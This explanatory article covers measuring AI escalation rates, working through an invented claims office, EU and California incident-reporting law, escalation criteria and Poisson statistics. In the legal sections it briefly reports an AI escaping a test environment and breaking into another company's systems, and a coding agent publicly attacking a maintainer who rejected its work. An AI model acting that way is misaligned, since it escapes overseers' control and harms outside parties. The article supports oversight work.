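# Measuring whether operators escalate problems with AI systems to oversight bodies

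## What an escalation is and why a low count is ambiguous

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) often rely on their own staff to catch its serious errors and report them to a body with the power to act, such as a safety committee, a board or a regulator. An escalation is a report that reaches such a body. Escalations are easy to count, but the count is hard to interpret because it depends on what staff and managers do as well as on how well the AI system works.

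The running example is an invented insurance claims office that employs 300 people to decide claims with the help of an AI system. The system processes each file and recommends that the office pay, reduce or refuse the claim. Together the staff make 120,000 AI-assisted decisions a year, or 400 each. An oversight board outside the claims teams can investigate the system or order changes to it. In one year the board receives 6 escalations. The escalation rate is the number of escalations divided by a measure of exposure, such as decisions made or hours operated, so here it is 5 per 100,000 decisions. The board wants to know whether this rate is good news.

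### Operators and oversight bodies

An operator is a person who uses, supervises or reviews the output of an AI system as part of their work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. In one, a tool analyses head CT scans and flags suspected bleeding. The radiologist who interprets the scan with the flags on screen is an operator, and so is the senior radiologist who audits the results. In another, software scores recorded job interviews, and the operator is the hiring manager who uses the scores to decide whom to invite.

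An oversight body is a committee, board, regulator or other authority outside the operator's team that can investigate or order changes. For the CT tool, it could be the hospital's clinical safety board or the medical device regulator. For the hiring software, it could be the compliance officers who can stop it. An operator's direct supervisor does not qualify, however senior. In air traffic control, which Gaube and colleagues also describe, controllers inform their supervisors, supervisors inform the safety and management teams, and those teams report to the regulator if necessary. A problem can therefore be reported to supervisors and managers but never reach the regulator. Some reports are also required by law. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act obliges organisations that deploy high-risk systems to report specified risks and incidents.

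### Overrides, corrections and complaints

Several everyday events resemble an escalation, and an office that counts them as escalations will get the wrong number.

An operator who overrides the system rejects its output and decides that one case independently. A radiologist who overrides the CT tool on a particular scan may also report the pattern of errors to the people who oversee the tool, which Gaube and colleagues treat as a separate act. Only the report can become an escalation. A count of overrides is not a good substitute for a count of escalations, because it is also ambiguous. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, cites an audit of VioGén, an algorithm Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. Officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, which may reflect trust in the tool or a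 lack of independent judgement. The briefing also describes Polish job centres where advisers had the authority to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. Few overrides in such a place would be weak evidence that the algorithm sorted people correctly.

If an operator in the claims office sees that the system has misread a policy, fixes the payment and tells no one, the immediate damage is repaired but the board has nothing to learn from. Hospital research shows how common this can be. The Harvard Gazette (2002) reported that Anita Tucker, then a doctoral student at Harvard Business School, watched nurses repeatedly search the nursery for security tags that had fallen off newborns' ankles. The nurses kept up excellent care, but the causes of the problems they solved stayed in place.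 Tucker and her colleague Amy Edmondson later analysed 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, with 194 process failures. According to the summary in Psych Safety's *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, they call the quick repair that lets a worker finish the task "first-order problem solving". PSQH's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, another secondary account of this line of research, reports that only 7% of nurses went on to communicate the problem.

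*Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting* compares corrections with reports at a Dutch chemical plant. The plant guaranteed that nobody would be punished for reporting, and its staff filed about two reports a day. Van der Schaaf and Kanse asked the operators on one shift to keep confidential diaries of errors that they had made and corrected themselves. Over 15 working days, 21 operators recorded 33 such errors and said they would have reported only 3 of them to the plant's own system. On average, they judged the potential consequences to be as serious as those of the incidents that staff normally reported. People may be readier to report a machine's mistakes than their own. Still, the plant had a healthy reporting culture by most standards, and its records missed nearly all of these events.

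A complaint comes from a person affected by the system's output, such as a claimant whose claim the office has refused. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes formal incident reporting from reports by affected people, which range from bug reports to police and news reports. It adds that some incidents may come to light only through reports by affected people, because neither the developer nor the user of the system can detect them. In the claims office, a complaint becomes an escalation if someone recognises a reportable problem in it and the report reaches the board. Complaints are worth logging separately as well, since a claimant can notice an error that every operator missed.

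### From a problem to the oversight board

An escalation is the last link in a chain of four steps.

1. A reportable problem occurs. This is an event that meets the written criteria for escalation, whether or not anyone reports it.
2. An operator notices it. The noticing rate is the share of reportable problems that an operator recognises as problems.
3. The operator reports it. The reporting rate is the share of noticed problems that the operator reports to anyone, usually a team leader.
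4. Someone forwards the report. The forwarding rate is the share of operators' reports that managers or reviewers pass on to the oversight body. A report that goes straight to the board counts as forwarded.

The count depends first on the written criteria for escalation. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested escalation criteria against ten AI incidents and found that criteria applied to each incident separately miss harms that accumulate over many cases. For example, a claims system that underpays thousands of people by a small amount each could fail to meet such criteria.

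Research on workplace injuries has used a similar chain for decades. Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman (2002), in *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance*, adapted an Australian model in which each step between an accident and the official statistics is a filter that lets only some cases through. The worker has to perceive the injury, connect it with the job and tell a supervisor, and the supervisor has to accept the report and log it. In a study they cite of 98 employees at several industrial facilities, more than 85% had a work-related illness or injury, but fewer than 5% had officially reported one. Most of these workers evidently knew that something was wrong with them, so the cases were lost after the first step. Cases can also be lost after workers report them. At a plastics plant, the human resources manager had restricted recordable injuries to those that required a hospital stay,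 cost more than $200 to treat or led to three doctor's appointments.

*Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a review of 20 US studies, describes the worker's own report as the first step of the reporting process. That is reasonable for injuries, because people can usually feel that they are hurt, but an operator who approves a wrong recommendation may have no sign of the error. For AI systems, how often operators notice problems therefore needs to be measured as a separate rate.

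Each rate applies only to the problems that survived the step before, so the rates multiply:

**expected escalations = decisions × problem frequency × noticing rate × reporting rate × forwarding rate**

Problem frequency is the share of decisions that involve a reportable problem. "Expected" means the average over many similar years; the count in any one year will vary by chance. Multiplying the last three rates gives the capture rate, the share of all reportable problems that reach the oversight body. The formula counts each problem once, even if several operators report it, and excludes reports of matters that turn out not to meet the criteria.

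It also uses averages, which can hide differences in severity. In the injury model, the cases that pass each filter are fewer and more severe than those that reach it. If the same is true in the claims office, the 6 problems that reach the board are worse than the typical problem, and the board cannot treat them as a representative sample.

### Two offices with the same count

The claims office could have 6 escalations whether it is healthy or troubled. The table gives an invented version of each case.

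| | Healthy office | Troubled office |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Problem frequency | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Reportable problems | 8 | 240 |
| Noticing rate | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Reporting rate | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Forwarding rate | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Capture rate | 0.77 | 0.025 |
| Expected escalations | 6.2 | 6.0 |

In the healthy office, 8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 comes to about 6, so the board hears of roughly three in four problems. In the troubled office, 240 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5 also comes to 6. Operators notice 60 of the 240 problems and report 12 of those, and managers forward 6 of the 12. The board never hears of the other 234.

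The troubled office has thirty times as many problems, but its board sees the same number of escalations, so no one can tell from the count alone which office it came from. The board knows how many decisions the office made and how many escalations arrived, but it doesn't know the other four quantities in the formula, and any combination of them that yields 6 escalations fits the records equally well. An office with 60 problems and a capture rate of 0.1 would also produce 6 escalations.

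Changes in the count are also ambiguous. If the troubled office persuades its operators to report 0.4 of the problems they notice instead of 0.2, the board will receive about 12 escalations a year and may conclude that the system has got worse, when the only change is that operators are reporting more. A count can also fall because people report less, which may look like an improvement. Official rates of workplace injury in the United States fell sharply during the 1990s, and Azaroff, Lax and colleagues argue in *Wounding the Messenger* that insecure jobs, falling wages and a vulnerable immigrant workforce probably contributed to the apparent decline by keeping employees from reporting injuries. They attribute only part of the decline to underreporting, so workplaces may also have become safer.

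Studying the reports more closely cannot remove this ambiguity. AHRQ's *Reporting Patient Safety Events*, a primer from the US federal agency for healthcare quality, classes voluntary reporting as passive surveillance, in contrast to active methods such as observing staff or reviewing patients' charts. The claims board needs an active method. It could have independent reviewers re-examine a sample of closed files, or it could use planted errors, which are mistakes that someone deliberately adds to the work to see whether operators notice and report them.

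### Three explanations of a low count

The simplest explanation for a low count is that there are few problems to report. This is true of the healthy office, so its board has little to fix. The board should check periodically that problems are still rare. Pressing operators for more reports would be a mistake, since they could comply only by escalating trivial matters.

A second possibility is that problems occur but operators do not notice them. Automation bias, which experiments have found even among experienced professionals, is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output and give too little weight to contrary evidence. It can produce omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the system's advice when it is wrong. Operators may also lack the time or information to check a recommendation.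 Remedies include more time per case, a clearer display of the evidence and training with examples of the system's failures. A confidential hotline would not help, because operators cannot report what they have not seen. Automated monitors can find some of the problems operators miss, but they miss others. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

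The count may also be low because of suppressed reporting, in which operators withhold reports of problems they noticed or someone above them stops the reports. The motive need not be to hide anything. None of the chemical-plant operators mentioned fear or shame as a reason for not reporting; they wrote, for example, that they had fully recovered from the mistake or that it had no consequences. Where operators withhold reports, the remedy may be to protect them from blame, or just to tell them clearly that the board wants to hear about errors already fixed. Where managers stop reports, operators need a way to reach the board without going through those managers.

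In the troubled office, operators miss many problems, and many of those they notice are never reported to the board. Fixing only one of these faults would still leave most problems unescalated. If training raised the noticing rate from 0.25 to 0.9 and nothing else changed, about 22 of 240 problems would reach the board, because operators would still withhold four in five of the problems they noticed and managers would still stop half of the reports. If the office instead raised its reporting and forwarding rates to those of the healthy office, about 51 problems would reach the board, and 180 would still go unnoticed.

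## Deciding what must be escalated and to whom

The number of escalations the claims board receives depends on what the office tells its operators to escalate. In the troubled office, operators notice 60 of the 240 reportable problems. Suppose they notice 40 in time to correct the payment and 20 only after the claimant has lost money, and that the 180 unnoticed problems all cause losses. The 40 corrected errors are near misses, meaning errors caught before they did harm. If the office changed its criteria to cover only actual losses, near misses would no longer be reportable, leaving 200 reportable problems, of which operators notice 20. With the same reporting and forwarding rates, the board would receive about 2 escalations a year instead of 6, even though neither the AI system nor the staff had changed.

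The noticing rate would also fall, from 0.25 to 0.1, because when an operator notices an error in time to prevent the loss, the event no longer meets the definition. Criteria limited to actual harm therefore make operators look less attentive than they are. A board that wants to judge how well operators catch errors has to include near misses.

### What the criteria must settle

The office must also decide whether to judge each file separately, which would let small underpayments to thousands of claimants go unreported. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, known as DORA, require firms to add together computer incidents that share a root cause.

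Escalation criteria also have to specify how sure an operator must be. Operators can often see that a recommendation is wrong without knowing why, so requiring proof of the cause will delay or prevent reports. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* describes OpenAI's much higher threshold for police referrals, which is a credible and imminent threat of harm. If operators in the claims office had to report only the problems they knew about, they would have no reason to look closely. The US law on child exploitation material that Van Dort discusses has a similar limit, since it requires online services to report what they know about but not to search for it.

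A deadline needs a starting point as well as a length. "Within five days" could mean five days from the error, from when an operator noticed it, or from when a manager confirmed it. The criteria should also name the recipient, since a report that stops with a team leader is not an escalation.

### Who must report under current law

The EU's AI Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The insurer that runs the claims office would be a deployer. The Act uses "operator" for companies such as these, not for their employees. The table compares the EU duties with those in two US state laws on the most capable "frontier" models. The EU duties come from the European Commission's *Article 26* and its consolidated text of *Article 73*, and the deadlines for California's SB 53 come from the Future of Privacy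 Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act builds on SB 53, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer | A risk arising from normal use | Without undue delay | Provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority | December 2027 or August 2028 |
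| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer | A serious incident | Immediately | Provider first, then importer or distributor and the authorities | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | A serious incident with at least a likely link to the system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority | August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Frontier developer | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or injury | California's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
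| RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | A safety incident | 72 hours | New York State | January 2027 |

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires those people to report problems they find. A claims operator, for example, would have to escalate a problem only if the employer's own rules required it.

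The employer, however, depends on its operators to meet its legal duty. The longest deadline in Article 73 runs from the day the provider or deployer "becomes aware" of the incident, and the article does not specify whether an operator's knowledge counts as the deployer's. An employer with no internal deadline could therefore miss the legal deadline before its managers learn of the incident. Article 73 allows a company to submit an incomplete first report before it finishes investigating. If a deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duties. According to Freshfields, draft guidance would apply this rule when the provider has not answered within 24 hours.

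A serious incident, in the definition that Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces, is one that leads directly or indirectly to any of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One underpaid claim would probably not qualify, but systematic discrimination against a group of claimants might. The deployer's duty to report risks is broader, because it applies even before any harm has happened. A deployer that identifies such a risk must also suspend the system, which gives managers a reason to avoid concluding that one exists.

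The EU postponed part of this scheme in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in a different chapter, which kept its original date of 2 August 2026, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Providers must therefore already report incidents involving high-risk systems, although most of the rules that define a high-risk system do not yet apply. It is unclear how much Article 73 requires in practice before December 2027. The Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, unless their design later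 changes significantly, so a claims system bought in 2026 might never come under those rules.

California's definition of a critical safety incident, in SB 53, covers much larger dangers: model tampering that causes serious harm, a catastrophic risk that materialises, loss of control that causes injury, and a model's deliberate evasion of its developer's safeguards. Harm counts as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. An insurer that only uses a frontier model has no duty to report under this law. But according to the statute text on CounselStack, members of the public may report to the state, so an operator could use that route. SB 53 also requires large developers to give their employees an anonymous internal channel for warnings about catastrophic risks.

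A July 2026 incident tested both sets of rules. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI has since asked California to amend SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security. Reporting triggers based on physical harm can miss such a break-in, which can be serious without injuring anyone.

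There seems to be no public count of reports under either law yet. California exempts the reports from public-records requests, according to the bill text that Sidley reproduces. SB 53 does require the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised annual summaries from January 2027, but these will be as ambiguous as the claims board's count.

### Testing criteria against real incidents

A set of criteria can look complete on paper and still miss the events it should catch. Gomez and colleagues looked for such gaps by drawing up their own criteria from rules in health, finance, cybersecurity and AI, and then applying them to ten documented incidents. They use "escalate" in a special sense, for incidents that need international coordination. Less urgent incidents receive an "alert" and the rest a "discard". Their eight criteria work as a sequence of questions:

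1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does existing law exclude the field, as it may for military uses?
3. Did the incident involve AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or a developer's loss of control? If so, it escalates at once, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents in a set period? If so, the assessor judges them together.
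5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The ten incidents came out as follows.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored hacking with Claude Code; mass production of sexualised deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian-linked disinformation planted in AI training data |
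| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked well for events with a clear start, severe harm and an identifiable AI cause, such as the hacking campaign. They excluded the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in it, and the military systems because existing law excluded them. They also excluded the school shooting, where the AI system might have helped detect the danger but did not cause it. Excluding such cases may be sensible for international coordination, but it would be a mistake for a board that oversees escalation, because the board needs to hear about warnings that staff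 failed to pass on.

The deepfakes and the psychological harm were harder to classify. Users made about 6,700 deepfakes an hour at the peak, but a single image might rate only 2 or 3 on the severity scale, where 4 is severe. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, yet few individual conversations would meet a severity threshold. Both cases qualified for escalation only because the fourth criterion grouped the events. The paper's account is not entirely consistent, because it reports that both cases passed the severity test as groups but also that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. The outcome seems to have depended partly on the assessors' judgement, and the paper notes that other assessors might have decided differently.

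Gomez and colleagues conclude that their own criteria miss less than current laws would. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents together. The AI Act recognises that harm can spread at scale but sets out no method for finding patterns. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) similarly argues that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 assumes one system and one occurrence. Gomez and colleagues also find that most legal triggers require confirmed harm, even where a developer can see the danger but not its consequences. Thresholds can also be impractical. A breach of fundamental rights is hard to detect in a developer's data, while SB 53's figures are easy to check but exclude much moderate harm. DORA's thresholds are lower and easier to apply, such as more than 100,000 affected clients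 or a disruption of over 24 hours.

Grouping does not help with what the paper calls standing conditions, continuing harms with no clear beginning or end. Reporting every sign of such a harm would produce endless reports that lose their meaning, while reporting none would leave the harm invisible. Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, in which a report becomes due when the rate, severity or distribution of a harm changes abnormally. Banks already track fraud losses this way. The method requires agreed categories of harm, continuous measurement and then a limit for each category. Few AI harms currently have enough data for a reliable baseline.

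A claims office makes thousands of similar decisions, so it can compare the number of corrections with the usual level. If operators normally correct 100 small underpayments in the 10,000 decisions they make each month, the office could require a report to the board when the number passes 150. This would catch a sudden fault but not an old one, whose errors are already part of the baseline. The office would therefore also need a fixed ceiling, such as a maximum share of underpaid claims in an independent review. It should also investigate a sharp fall in corrections, because operators may have stopped noticing errors.

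### The danger of too many reports

Broader reporting criteria and penalties for not reporting can produce so many reports that the recipient learns less from them. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models this problem for banks, which must report suspected money laundering to the government. A bank pays to check a transfer and receives an imperfect signal of whether it is criminal. The bank then chooses whether to file a report, but it cannot convey how suspicious it finds the transfer. The government decides how hard to investigate, and it fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, but not for false alarms.

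A bank that sees a reassuring signal still faces a small risk of being wrong. It will report the transfer anyway when

**chance of laundering × chance that investigators uncover it × fine > cost of a report**

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of transfers are criminal and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The chance of laundering is about 8% after a worrying signal and 0.1% after a reassuring one. If a report costs $100 and investigators uncover a tenth of unreported laundering, the bank will report every transfer, even those with a reassuring signal, once the fine exceeds about $890,000. A report that used to indicate an 8% chance of laundering then indicates only the 1% that applies to any transfer, so the reports no longer help the government tell which transfers are more likely to be criminal.

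Fines can also be so low that the bank saves money by not checking at all. As fines rise, prosecutions in the model first increase and then fall back to their original level. The model also implies that fines should be lower when laundering does more harm, because the government will investigate harder and each unreported crime will be more likely to lead to a fine. Takáts proposes smaller fines, periods without fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report.

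His evidence from the United States fits the model but does not prove it. Banks and other deposit-taking institutions increased their reports by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Fines also rose, and the financial crime agency complained of "defensive filing", but prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. These are national totals from a period that included the attacks of 11 September 2001 and major changes in the law, so other causes could explain the pattern.

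An Italian study, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), tests more directly whether pressure produces useless reports. It compared the reports that banks filed before and after inspections, using other banks to allow for general trends. Banks reported more after inspections, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This does not refute Takáts, because inspections are not the same as very large fines, but it suggests that an authority can press for more reports without ruining their quality.

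AI oversight shares some features of the model. An operator often cannot be certain that a recommendation is wrong, and an employer may punish a missed problem more readily than a false alarm. But the result for banks depends on the government knowing only whether a report exists, whereas the claims operator can attach the file, explain what seems wrong and rate its severity. The number of reports is also very different. If each of the 300 operators sent one report a month, the board would receive 3,600 a year. At 15 minutes each, a first reading would take 900 hours, or roughly half of one person's working year. The office could plan for that work, although the reports would lose their value if nobody read them.

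A fee or any other deterrent to reporting would be premature for an office with 6 escalations a year. The more useful lesson from Takáts is to avoid severe penalties for honest failures to report, and to collect enough detail for the board's staff to sort urgent reports from minor ones.

### A criterion for the claims office

"Escalate serious errors" would leave each operator to decide what is serious. The EU's legal definition has a similar weakness: *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* identifies the difficulty of assessing its threshold uniformly. The claims office could instead give its operators this rule:

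> Report a file if the AI system's recommendation (a) differs by €1,000 or more from the payment that the policy requires, (b) would refuse a claim that the policy covers, whatever its value, or (c) contains the same kind of error that you have seen in at least two other files in the past 30 days, whatever its size. Report it even if you corrected the error and nobody lost money. You do not need to know the cause. If you are unsure what the policy requires, report the file and mark it "unsure". Tell your team leader by the end of the next working day after you notice the problem. The team leader must send the report to the oversight board within five working days. You may also send it to the board yourself.

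The office would count each repeated error as one problem, however many files it affected. The rule also leaves some patterns to the office's own monitoring. An operator handles about 33 files a month, so one operator will rarely see an error three times if it occurs once in every 100 files.

To check that operators apply the rule the same way, the board could prepare 100 short case summaries, about half of them reportable. Each summary should state what the system recommended and what the policy required, so that the exercise measures how operators classify problems separately from how well they notice them. Ordinary files would be a poor test because only 1 in 500 in the troubled office contains a reportable problem, and two operators who never reported anything would agree perfectly.

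Suppose two operators judge the 100 summaries without consulting each other. Both would report 40 of them and neither would report another 40. The first operator alone would report 12, and the second alone would report 8. They agree on 80%, but some of that is luck, since two people who answered at random in the same proportions would agree on about 50%. A standard measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

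**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

The operators' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Comparing only the totals would have hidden their disagreement, because the first operator would send 52 reports and the second 48.

The board should then look at the 20 disputed cases. If most involve claims that the system would partly refuse, for instance, the rule needs a sentence on partial refusals. The board should also compare the operators' answers with its own, since two people can agree and both be wrong. After rewriting the rule, it should repeat the exercise with new summaries and a larger group of operators from different teams.

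## Calculating an escalation rate from few events

Once operators apply the rule in much the same way, the board can calculate an escalation rate. The same 6 escalations can look better or worse depending on what the board divides them by. A count this small can also halve from one year to the next by chance.

### Choosing a denominator

The claims office's escalation rate has four plausible denominators, or measures of exposure. The table uses two invented assumptions: operators spend half an hour on each decision, and, in the troubled version of the office, claimants' complaints reveal 40 reportable problems, 1 of which the board had already heard about.

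| Denominator | Amount in a year | Rate | What the rate can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted decisions | 120,000 | 5 per 100,000 | Some claims are much harder than others |
| Operator hours | 60,000 | 1 per 10,000 | Operators may be rushing |
| Operators | 300 | 2 per 100 | One person may have sent every report |
| AI errors found by other means | 40 | 1 in 40, or 2.5% | Nobody may have found the other errors |

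Decisions are the best main denominator here because the system can be wrong in any of them, and the operator can notice. Hours suit work without separate decisions, such as watching a control room, but an hourly rate can be misleading when an office speeds up. Suppose managers halve the time per claim, operators notice fewer problems, and escalations fall from 6 to 3 for the same number of claims. Hours fall from 60,000 to 30,000, so the hourly rate stays at 1 per 10,000, while the rate per decision correctly halves.

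Dividing by the number of operators has a similar fault. If the office cut its staff to 150 and gave the remaining operators the same claims, the rate would rise to 4 per 100 operators even if the number of escalations stayed at 6.

The office can best approximate the capture rate by taking errors found by other means and counting only the escalations that match them. Complaints are a biased source of these errors because few claimants complain about being overpaid. A random audit of closed files would be less biased.

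### Disengagement reports in California

California's rules for self-driving cars specified both the event to count and the miles to divide by, but companies' figures were still not comparable. From 2014, manufacturers testing on public roads had to report each year to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) how often their cars "disengaged" from self-driving mode. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of that mode after the technology failed, or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Manufacturers also had to report how many miles each car drove itself each month. The test driver was an operator, the DMV was an oversight body, and the company decided which of the driver's takeovers to report to the DMV.

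According to Claims Journal (2020), Waymo reported one disengagement per 13,219 miles for 2019, Cruise one per 12,221, Zoox about one per 1,700 and Apple about one per 118. The companies were counting different things, so these rates are not directly comparable.

Apple's figures changed the most. Until June 2018 it counted every takeover, including those its policy required near roadworks or approaching emergency vehicles. Apple's letter to the DMV, as reported by AppleInsider, gives 40,198 manual takeovers and 36,359 software disengagements in 24,604 miles, or about three per mile. From July, Apple counted only "important" disengagements, meaning those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. It recorded 28 in 56,135 miles, which MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) converts to one per 2,005 miles. The rate had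 fallen more than 6,000-fold, and it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the drop came from better driving. Claims Journal later described Apple's 118 miles per disengagement in 2019 as an improvement on one mile the year before, but it would be a steep decline from the 2,005 miles of late 2018.

Cruise appears to have interpreted "failure" narrowly. Insurance Journal's *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don’t Add Up* (2018), a column by the industry analyst Edward Niedermeyer, describes four takeovers that outsiders witnessed but Cruise did not report. In two of them, the car stopped behind a taco truck or a bus until the driver steered around it. Cruise apparently did not count these as failures because the car's software was still computing a response.

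Other companies left out manual takeovers they considered unnecessary, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). A company can judge whether a takeover was necessary by simulating what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, as Waymo did in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). This can help the company find the takeovers that mattered most. But if a company used simulations to decide what to report, the regulator would have to trust the company's simulator.

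The companies also tested in different conditions. Cruise did all its Californian testing in San Francisco, while others included suburbs and freeways, where drivers usually intervene less. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) pooled 24 months of reports and found about 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles for Waymo and Cruise, 0.2 for Pony AI and 0.6 for Zoox. Pooling reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't remove differences in the companies' definitions and routes.

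Publishing the rates may also have changed what drivers did. Chris Urmson, then head of the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that judging companies by disengagements put pressure on test drivers deciding whether to act. The industry's objections were partly self-interested, though. Waymo (2019) publicised a 50% fall in its disengagement rate, but said a year later that the measure offered no relevant insight into its cars' capabilities.

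The DMV always warned against comparing companies, including in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), which covers the year to November 2025. The reports also exclude cars operating under deployment permits, so a company's miles disappeared from the series as its cars moved from testing into commercial service.

The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 and announced them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules replace disengagements with system failures, which are malfunctions that prevent the car from reliably doing its part of the driving. Under the adopted text, companies must file monthly reports of every time a test driver takes over because of such a failure, regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened. They must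 also report their miles and state when no failure occurred, so that the DMV can distinguish a month without failures from a missing report. This reporting starts 120 days after the rules take effect, which is late August 2026 if they took effect on adoption.

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* justifies the change by saying that disengagement reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and offered no meaningful insight into safety. The old definition covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety, so the DMV describes its old rule more broadly than the rule was worded.

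The new measure still requires someone to judge whether the system malfunctioned, so a car that hesitates behind a taco truck might again go unreported. Another new requirement requires less judgement. On roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, companies must report any braking that slows a car by at least 3 metres per second at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for half a second or more. The claims office could similarly have its software log every payment that an operator changes by €1,000 or more. The log would include corrections that operators never mentioned, but not errors they missed.

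### How uncertain the rate is

Even with a perfect definition, 6 is a small number. If escalations arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution:

**chance of exactly k escalations = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!**

Here m is the long-run average number of escalations per year, e is about 2.718, and k! means k × (k − 1) × ... × 1. The board does not know m, but it can work out which values are compatible with a count of 6. The chance of 6 or more escalations would be 2.5% if m were 2.2, and the chance of 6 or fewer would be 2.5% if m were 13.1. These two values of m are the ends of the exact 95% interval. The office made 120,000 decisions, so dividing both ends by 1.2 gives about 1.8 to 10.9 escalations per 100,000 decisions.

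The office's true escalation rate could be less than half the observed 5 per 100,000, or more than double it. If the board calculated an interval this way every year, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate, as long as the Poisson assumptions held. The interval accounts only for chance, so it is the same for the healthy and troubled offices.

Counting ten reports of the same software fault as ten escalations would violate the assumption of independence, so the office's rule of counting a repeated error once also matters here.

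For a year with no escalations, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the exposure. This is called the rule of three, and it works because the chance of seeing no events, e^(−m), falls to 5% when the expected number of events, m, is about 3. A year without escalations in 120,000 decisions would therefore be compatible with a rate of up to 2.5 per 100,000. For a team of 10 operators who together make 4,000 decisions a year, the limit would be 75 per 100,000, which is 15 times the office's observed rate, so a year without escalations would give the board almost no information about that team's rate.

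### Judging a rise or fall

Suppose escalations fall from 6 one year to 1 the next, while the number of decisions stays the same. If the true average were 6 a year, the chance of 1 or fewer would be e^(−6) × (1 + 6), or about 0.017. This calculation overstates the evidence for a change because it treats the first year's count as the true average. The true average might be 4 in both years, with the first count high and the second low by chance.

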